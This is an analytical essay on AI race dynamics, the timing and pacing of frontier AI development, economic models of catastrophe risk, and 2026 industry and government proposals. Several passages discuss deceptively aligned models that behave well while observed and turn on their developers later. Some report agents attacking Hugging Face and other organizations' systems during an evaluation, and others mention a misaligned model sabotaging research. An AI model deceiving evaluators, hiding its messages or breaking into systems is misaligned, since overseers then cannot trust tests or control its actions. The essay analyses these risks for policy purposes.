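The argument applied when work on agents was neglected, which is no longer the case. Christiano observed that the time recovered must average zero across all kinds of progress, because if everything happens a day sooner, powerful AI also arrives a day sooner. The time recovered tends to be negative for work that already attracts heavy investment. His reasoning therefore can't justify speeding up AI in general, and it gives little support to investing even more in agents in 2026.

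### Releasing weaker systems first

Altman also defended releasing AI gradually in his essay, arguing that people and institutions need to experience the benefits and faults of successive systems to adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI hoped that releasing weaker systems would help it avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Altman added that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI later said it expected general AI to come through steady improvements and wanted to learn about safety from current systems instead of planning for theoretical ones.

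This makes sense for faults that appear in ordinary use. Suppose a fault occurs at random in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a million users with one conversation each will together see it about ten times. But someone still has to notice the fault, and the gap in Anthropic's filter against chemical and biological misuse lasted 11 months.

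The argument for gradual release supports small steps, though people sometimes mistake it for an argument for speed. A developer could release the same ten modest improvements over ten years or ten months, but only the slower schedule leaves a year to find and fix each system's faults before the next one arrives. An early start can help if the developer uses the extra time to take smaller steps. If the developer only reaches the most dangerous systems sooner, society has less time to adapt. Altman also wrote in his essay that safety had to progress faster relative to capabilities, and a race makes that harder.

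Experience is a much poorer guide to a system that behaves well because it knows people are watching. Such a system could cooperate through every release and turn against its developers only when it was strong enough to succeed, so even a million uneventful conversations would be very weak evidence that it was safe.

Deception weakens safety tests, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is secretly misaligned. An aligned model would pass the tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model is clumsy and would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate from 10% to about 2%. If a misaligned model is a skilled deceiver and would pass 99% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate slightly above 10%. The developer may not know how skilled a misaligned model would be at deception, and so may not know whether a pass is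 reassuring.

The best reply is that AIs that deceive people clumsily will come before ones that do it well, so gradual development gives people a chance to catch them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the agents left messages that investigators could later read. More capable agents might have hidden their messages. However, the attack happened during an evaluation and did not result from a product release. It therefore supports studying strong models closely, which developers can do without releasing them or rushing to build the next one.

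The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses doubt that encountering smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach anyone how to make them safe. Developers train these systems instead of designing their goals, and nobody knows how to make one reliably care about what its makers want. This view is too pessimistic if it means that developers learn nothing from experience, since they have found and corrected many faults. But a fault that takes days to find may take years to understand. If developers only train away the misbehavior they can see, later models may still misbehave in ways they can't detect.

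### Other dangers during a delay

Until superintelligence is created, the world remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats. These are state hazards, meaning that their cumulative risk grows with time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats the creation of superintelligence as a one-time risk, after which total risk would probably stop rising. By then, either superintelligence would have caused a catastrophe or an aligned superintelligence could prevent the other threats. On this view, delaying superintelligence increases the cumulative risk from those threats.

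How much that matters depends on the background risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set the present risk of existential catastrophe from human activity at about 0.1% a year, following a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. They cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, so natural disasters add almost nothing.

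As an illustration, suppose that all dangers other than AI add up to 0.1% a year and that an aligned superintelligence would end them at once. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of risk, because 1 − 0.999^10 is just under 1%. To pay for itself, the delay must cut the risk from AI by more than about one point. The exact figure is a little lower, because people who die in a nuclear war can't also die in an AI catastrophe. If r is the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe without the delay, b is the background risk per year and n is the number of years, the required cut is

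(1 − r) × ((1 − b)^−n − 1)

The table applies this to ten years.

| Background risk per year | Required cut if AI risk starts at 10% | Required cut if AI risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.1% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 9.5 points | 5.3 points |

If the background risk is 0.1% a year, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% would need a ten-year delay for preparation to remove about a tenth of that risk to be worthwhile, which is a modest requirement if safety research works at all. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% would need the delay to remove almost a fifth of it. At a background risk of 1% a year, the delay would have to remove nearly all of a 10% risk from AI, and faster development would look much better.

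Few people who favor speed on these grounds say how large they think the background risk is. A risk of 0.1% a year is already high, since it comes to almost 10% a century, nearly a hundred times the estimate for nuclear war that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses. The illustration also favors speed by assuming that an aligned superintelligence would end every other danger immediately. If it ended only half of them, the delay would need to reduce misalignment risk by only about half as much to be worthwhile. Slower progress may also lower some of the other risks, for example if better models make it easier to build a biological weapon.

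### Does faster growth make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more general case for speed, covering technology as a whole. In their simplest model, the hazard δ, meaning the yearly risk of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, depends only on how advanced technology is. The chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is

S = exp(−∫ δ dt)

where the integral adds up the hazard over all future time. Faster progress means less time at each level of technology, so each level contributes less to the total. A leap that skips ten years removes those years of danger, even if the world just after the leap is more dangerous than the world just before it. If the hazard never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary speed-up only changes the date. Within this model, then, acceleration can help humanity's long-term chances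 and can't hurt them.

If technology stagnated permanently and the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years. That is a strong argument against abandoning technology forever, but a much weaker one against a ten-year delay, which humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving at the same annual risk.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls because richer people give up more for safety. As people get richer, an additional dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and pollution can follow the same pattern as a country develops. Whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If it loses value too slowly, catastrophe is eventually certain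 even under the best policy in the model.

In their example, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years of economic growth, at 2% a year, raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. That would be an excellent result for economic growth, but it is small compared with the risks many researchers attribute to superintelligence.

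The result also requires protective technologies to speed up along with all the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on other technology. If technology grows slowly, the total hazard over all time is finite and the world might survive. But speeding up technology alone makes the total infinite, so catastrophe becomes certain. People who think alignment needs years of work that can't be hurried have this kind of case in mind.

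The simplest model leaves out the danger of making an advance, as opposed to living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides from January 2025 give the example of building an AI with an unknown but immediate impact. If the yearly danger rises in proportion to the speed of progress, going faster doesn't change the total, because the greater danger lasts for fewer years. If it rises more steeply, going faster raises the total. A good policy response can reverse this, but only once society is already making sacrifices for safety, which in their main example doesn't happen for another 25 years.

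Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract of their newer version, from December 2025, that the lowest-risk growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) takes the paper to mean that slowing technology usually makes civilization less safe and that danger has to be "outrun". That doesn't follow, because according to a passage the newsletter quotes, the safest rate can be finite, and faster growth above that rate adds risk.

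Suppose that one stage of progress at today's pace carries one percentage point of risk from the time it takes and four from the advance itself, and that halving the pace doubles the risk from time and halves the risk from the advance. The total falls from five points to four. Halving the pace again brings it back to five, and stopping altogether leaves the world exposed to the risk from time forever. In this invented example, the safest pace is half of today's.

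Others doubt that wealth will bring safety. *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports David Thorstad's objection to Aschenbrenner's earlier model, which treated consumption as the source of existential risk. Thorstad thinks technological growth is a more plausible source of the worst dangers, so these might not shrink even if richer people are willing to consume less. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper, technology itself can raise the hazard, which they believe answers his objection. A participant in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised the concern that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, and the newer model doesn't remove this problem.

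Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that governments respond well to danger, and concede that a severe and lasting failure of policy could overturn their result. They also say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technology, since growth lowers the risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Governments could do this while holding back the most powerful AI. If they halved a background risk of 0.1% a year, that risk would total about half a percentage point over a ten-year delay to superintelligence, so the delay would reduce overall risk if it cut the risk from AI by more than that.

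## Why do developers keep racing when they fear the risk?

Many people who build advanced AI want the whole industry to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support international work on the tools for slowing development, according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic's draft share prospectus, which leaked two months later, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A company can sincerely fear a disaster and still gain by speeding up if it keeps the reward for speed and shares the danger with everyone else.

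Suppose three AI companies are worth $1 trillion each. One of them can speed up, which would take $15 billion of expected profit from its rivals but add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. The added danger costs it $10 billion on average, so it comes out $5 billion ahead, while the three companies together lose $30 billion. The others face the same choice, and if all three speed up, their gains from one another cancel out and each loses $30 billion. A company that holds back alone does even worse, because it loses profit to its rivals and still faces the danger they create. These figures are invented, and they leave out the losses to everyone outside the companies, which would be far larger.

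### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, so more caution makes a team less likely to win. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

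Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More competitors therefore mean less safety. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with many rivals it probably won't, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

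If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. So a leader with a close rival takes large risks. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
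| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. The conclusion that knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous also depends on each team choosing its level of safety only once. A team that learns its rival is close can then respond only by cutting safety, but in a race lasting years it could offer to slow down if the rival did too.

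### What a common speed limit would change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to the takeoff model Gan had used to study pauses. Each of three companies chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research throughout the takeoff. Each also uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a prize worth half the industry's value, and arriving early improves a company's odds. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

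Gan compares this race with a common rule, a single research share for every company that maximizes their combined value.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
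| Common rule that delays the end by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research, but progress continues because compute doubles every six months and better models make research more productive. The rule is based only on the companies' own money, so even companies that cared about nobody else would choose it if they could choose together.

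Acting alone, they choose differently. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the monthly hazard of catastrophe, added up over the takeoff period. A racing company accepts the delay only if

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan's figures are 3, 0.25%, 0.075 and 0.5, which give a threshold of 8.3% a month. Under a common rule the threshold is only r, or 0.25%, because nobody gains or loses a place in the race. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

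The prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that 8.3% threshold, but this overstates its part in the result, because a company that counts only a third of the danger also gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. If each company counted all the danger from its own research and still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%. The prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the prize and the undercounting of danger can be removed.

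The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose a research share of 50%. The model therefore shows how strong competition must be to explain such a race and how much a common rule could then reduce the risk, not whether companies will race this hard. If the race instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

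No strength of contest reproduces the assumed race when a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same danger then falls in fewer months, so a company avoids more of it by hurrying through them. If its rivals spend 50%, it does better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible than by matching them. Companies facing a nine-month or 12-month takeoff would still race, spending 95% on research if Gan keeps the contest at its original strength. The fit also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because companies that discount the future and ignore their rivals' losses would then spend more than 50% even without a prize. The survey medians of 5% to 10% are below that limit, though they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Someone who thinks the risk is that low even at full speed can't use this model to argue that the prize causes the race.

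### Restraint by one company, and openness by all

If one of Gan's companies alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would bring. The restrained company removes nearly all the danger from its own research, but two-thirds of the original danger came from its rivals. The rivals slow a little in this case because they already have a better chance at the prize. With a smaller prize, modest restraint by one company would make its rivals speed up. A voluntary promise by all three to keep the common pace wouldn't hold either, since each would gain by breaking it.

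Complete openness slows the companies in Gan's model to the coordinated pace. If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, they all have the same knowledge and none can get ahead. A company's extra research then advances the shared technology by only a third as much as it would have advanced the company's own. The company no longer gets the full benefit of speed in return for a third of the danger, so it weighs the two as the industry would.

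Real openness falls far short of this. A company that publishes its findings six months late has a six-month head start, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, and people who want to misuse them. Releasing a finished AI model for anyone to download is therefore not enough to produce Gan's result. Most companies also wouldn't choose full openness, because it slows the race by removing the profit from winning.

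### Can rivals restrain each other?

In Gan's model, companies choose a single pace and never react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms can see how far the other has got and change speed at any moment. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

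When racing carries little danger, the firms can't sustain permanent restraint, because either one gains by breaking away. When the danger is high, they can't sustain constant racing, because a leader gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never does. At intermediate danger, either racing or restraint can last, and the firms may be stuck in a race that both would rather leave. In one numerical example, a leader whose rival always races keeps racing too, because slowing down would lower its payoff from 0.3448 to 0.3396, a loss of only 1.5%.

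Fear of catastrophe can lead companies to hold back without a government rule, provided they share the fear and start early enough. If AI is already far above the safety threshold, companies give up so much by waiting for safety to catch up that even those willing to cooperate keep racing. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

For restraint to hold, firms also have to see what their rivals are doing. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so one company could build a lead in secret. When the danger is intermediate, restraint fails if this secrecy lasts too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could solve this problem. OpenAI has joined Anthropic in promising evaluators this kind of access, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

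Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model can't respond to a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. AI companies compete for years and can react to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit most of the race better. Armstrong and colleagues' model could fit better near the end, when a small lead might decide the outcome and companies may have no time to respond.

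### Should a careful developer try to arrive first?

Some people accept that racing is dangerous but would rather a careful company win than a reckless one, because a careful leader could stop to fix problems that a rival would ignore. After a White House meeting in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of the need to win the AI race and to do so safely, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

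The argument depends on how much danger the attempt to win adds. Suppose superintelligence carries a 40% risk if a careful company builds it first and an 80% risk if a reckless one does. If the careful company has a one in three chance of winning, the overall risk is about 67%. Speeding up might raise its chance to one in two, which would lower the overall risk to 60%. But if its rivals speed up in response and both risks rise by ten points, the overall risk becomes 70%. In this example, the careful company does more harm than good if speeding up adds more than about seven points to both risks.

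A developer with a narrow lead may have little room for caution. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information and an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it insisted on more safety, it would lose the race to a less careful team.

Rendall and colleagues add that a race between countries to build superintelligence would draw time and money away from safety research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety harder. They fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

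Developers are also poor judges of their own caution. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That same month, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers. Competition may not be why they dismissed the warnings, but outsiders should give little weight to a company's belief that it is more careful than its competitors.

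The argument is stronger as a reason for a careful company to use a lead it already has for safety work. If one company is a year ahead and uses ten months of that year on safety, the world is probably better off than if the companies had been level. The argument is also stronger if the first aligned superintelligence could stop reckless developers, a possibility that isn't included in Gan's model. Neither point supports racing by a company that must speed up the whole field to get ahead.

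### Will customers make companies careful?

Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang think companies have enough reason to be careful without a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg wrote in a September 2026 post that people won't want agents that don't do what they're asked, so companies have a natural incentive to align them. *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

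They are right about faults that customers notice. A company whose agent spends people's money on the wrong things will lose business. Gan's model suggests how much customers could reduce the risk by rewarding trustworthiness more than early arrival. If a head start counted half as much toward the prize, racing companies would use 8% of their compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. If a head start didn't count at all, the chance would fall to 12%. But customers would have to be willing to wait for a safer product, and they may not be, even if they want one.

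Customers also can't punish a company for harm they don't see or suffer. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation, before any customer could judge them. An agent can harm someone else while doing exactly what its user asks. A deceptive model might satisfy its users until it was too late to switch to another. Huang's advice to pause after finding a danger works only if companies find it in time and the damage is reversible.

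In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, companies may race even though they know a catastrophe would wipe out their future profits. Zuckerberg said Meta devotes a significant majority of its compute to serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement. That may well make Meta safer, but if its rivals don't follow, Gan's result for a single restrained company applies.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that leading AI companies neglect research on unlikely but catastrophic failures. Larger training runs reliably improve their products, while the benefits of such research come later, and the race for market dominance makes companies focus on the short term. The paper appeared before the incidents of summer 2026, so companies may be doing more now. But Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses and should know what they want, doesn't think the market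 is enough to ensure safety. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) describes companies and countries in a race "without rules" and asks for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

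1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text allows that laws may follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a move toward self-regulation that leaves several questions open. Duball quotes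 Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the risks.

The accord sets no limit on speed, so companies still have an incentive to race. In Gan's model, it could nonetheless lower the risk by making them put more effort into safety. If every company used 25% of its compute for safety research instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%, but the accord doesn't require any particular share. If companies used 25% and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

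Racing companies also offset part of any improvement in safety by speeding up. When a delay would remove less danger, they have less reason to wait. In this example, they raise capability research from 50% of compute to 75%, the most that safety spending leaves available. Similarly, if audits made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the old pace, but only to 66% once the companies sped up. Making the accord's four layers legally binding would not change this, because each company would still choose its own speed.

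Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the outside auditors could also make mutual restraint easier to sustain by telling each company whether its rivals are secretly pulling ahead. But the accord as written doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and an auditor who reports only to one company's board doesn't reassure the others. Companies could share this information at the regular meetings, although Gan notes that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

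## How much time would slowing down buy?

A company that would lose by slowing down alone can still ask for a rule that slows every company, and in 2026 many people in the industry asked for one. Their proposals range from a two-week wait before a company uses a new model for research to international agreements that might last for decades. Estimates of the time these proposals would gain range from two or three days to many years.

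### The turn toward slowing down

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, so that the world would have the option to slow down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. One version of the statement lists 1,171 names, fewer than the 1,386 that Fudenberg and Koh give. The signers included company leaders, among them Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

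In September, Amodei called for capability gains to slow right away and proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

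OpenAI's leaders also favor pacing AI development. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Altman told Fortune that rules and standards were "not at a place" for AI development to continue. OpenAI's chief research officer signed the July statement too. But neither Altman's remarks nor the statement commits OpenAI to a specific limit or waiting period.

President Trump objected the day after Amodei's September essay appeared. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but worried about giving up the American lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, and he thought that winning would help with the risks. Winning may help with the risk that a hostile government misuses AI, but the argument is much less convincing for misaligned superintelligence, because the country that builds such a system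 first would not control it.

China's government also objected, calling the appeals fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "confrontation and malicious competition". The remarks TechRadar quotes do not rule out a joint slowdown.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

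1. companies assess the risks whenever they start to train or internally deploy a new leading model;
2. government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models;
3. evaluators work inside the companies;
4. a speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding;
5. the pace of the most advanced AI depends on progress in safety.

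The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the period. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

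Anthropic then adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were still unsatisfactory in January.

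Supporters of "pacing" mean different things by it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how it would work, so opponents attack proposals that supporters never made and supporters promise benefits that might not follow. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean W. Ball, who signed the July statement, wants a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. IFP, an American think tank, would not slow development until automated research crossed a defined danger threshold, and would then push companies to move resources into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when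 the driver should stop the car.

### From three days to a year

Häggström complains that numbers are missing, and the AI Futures Project has tried to supply them. Lifland used the project's forecasting model to estimate how much each of Amodei's measures would delay the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), two of the project's researchers, roughly estimated the delay from a limit on research compute.

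| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks until full automation of AI research, 4 weeks until AI beats top experts |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months until full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months until AI beats top experts |
| At most 15% of compute for capability research, from January 2027 | about a year until an intelligence explosion |

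The figures for the first three measures are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent support.

The effects are so unequal because research continues during every one of these delays. A company that has to wait before using its newest model works with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research g times as fast as the last. During a wait of w days, the company then loses only about

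w × (1 − 1/g)

days of progress. If each model makes research 30% faster, a 60-day wait costs 14 days and a 14-day wait costs three. But the company pays this cost again with every model. Over six generations, the number Häggström assumes, the losses add up to about 83 days and 19 days. The 30% is invented, but the results are of roughly the same size as Lifland's. The repetition also explains why each waiting period delays the later milestone by more than the earlier one.

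By the same formula, a training run that starts six weeks late causes a one-time delay of about ten days. Even that figure is too high, because researchers keep improving their methods during those six weeks, and the delayed run can use the improvements. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but the true figure is still far below six weeks.

A waiting period delays development more if AI is improving itself quickly. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay progress by 30 days per model instead of 14. So people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research have little reason to oppose a waiting period, since their own forecast implies that it would cause little delay.

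Lifland may overestimate how much time the 60- to 90-day wait would buy. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid the wait by improving a model in many small steps. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" that he hoped for in September. But the waiting period is only one of his principles, and nobody can estimate the effect of the others until someone specifies how strict they would be.

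A delay can also be useful without postponing superintelligence by much. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic used the time before its next training run to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a substantial benefit from a delay that may set its progress back by three days. It also suggests that a company working at full speed can overlook many weaknesses.

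### Limiting the compute for research

The 15% cap has a larger effect because it reduces the research itself. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the company's pace for as long as the rule lasted. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers or study safety.

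How well a cap works depends on accurate accounting. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. Sorting is the difficult part, because much research improves both safety and capability. Larsen and Dean would count anything that helps capability as capability research.

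The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests another solution. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would pay for all the work but share the benefit with its competitors. Publication also has a drawback, because a company may leave its best methods out of safety experiments to keep them secret, making the experiments less relevant.

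In the model behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete. On METR's latest trend, models would then take about 45 months, instead of about 22, to get from tasks that take a person 27 hours to tasks that take a working year. But the model assumes that algorithmic progress would slow too, which is less certain now that AI does more of the research.

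When the extra months come matters as much as how many there are. A constant cap gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time late in the takeoff period, when haste is most dangerous and AIs can do more to help with alignment. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof objects to pauses for a similar reason and prefers limits on research compute that change as capabilities grow. Another of the AI Futures Project's options is to let companies do research only with models at least nine months old. This would slow the later stages more than a cap does, and would delay when a misaligned model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

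Gan calculates that, in his scenario, a 12-month pause devoted to safety research reduces risk most at the very start of takeoff, because what researchers learn then protects against every later model. Waiting is better only under assumptions less favorable to early research. If stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless by the end, the best time to start is month 9.2 of 18. Even then, pausing at that point lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start, so pausing at all matters far more than choosing between those two dates. Near the end of takeoff, even a pause devoted to safety research increases risk.

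### Promising both safety and a deadline

A government that paces AI may want to promise that the danger will stay below some limit and that its companies will not fall too far behind foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk from each company at, for example, 1% a month. It admits that this is enormous compared with the one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that the US aviation regulator allows. The project also thinks the leading country could halt for about a year before its closest rival caught up. Gan asks whether a government could keep the danger below its limit without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months.

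Takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months in Gan's scenario, so 30 months are available. By the end, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the limit, which Gan sets at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Safety research has to cut that danger in half almost six times. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The minimum time for learning is

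ln(57) / (0.236 × a)

months, where 0.236 measures the fastest possible monthly learning and a is safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the later danger, relative to Gan's scenario. If a is 1, the answer is about 17.2 months, which fits.

If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum rises to more than 34 months, and no policy can meet the government's limits on both risk and delay. At any productivity below 0.57, the government would have to accept more risk or more delay. These results don't depend on the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario. If the overall risk is lower and the government lowers its risk limit in proportion, the required productivity stays the same.

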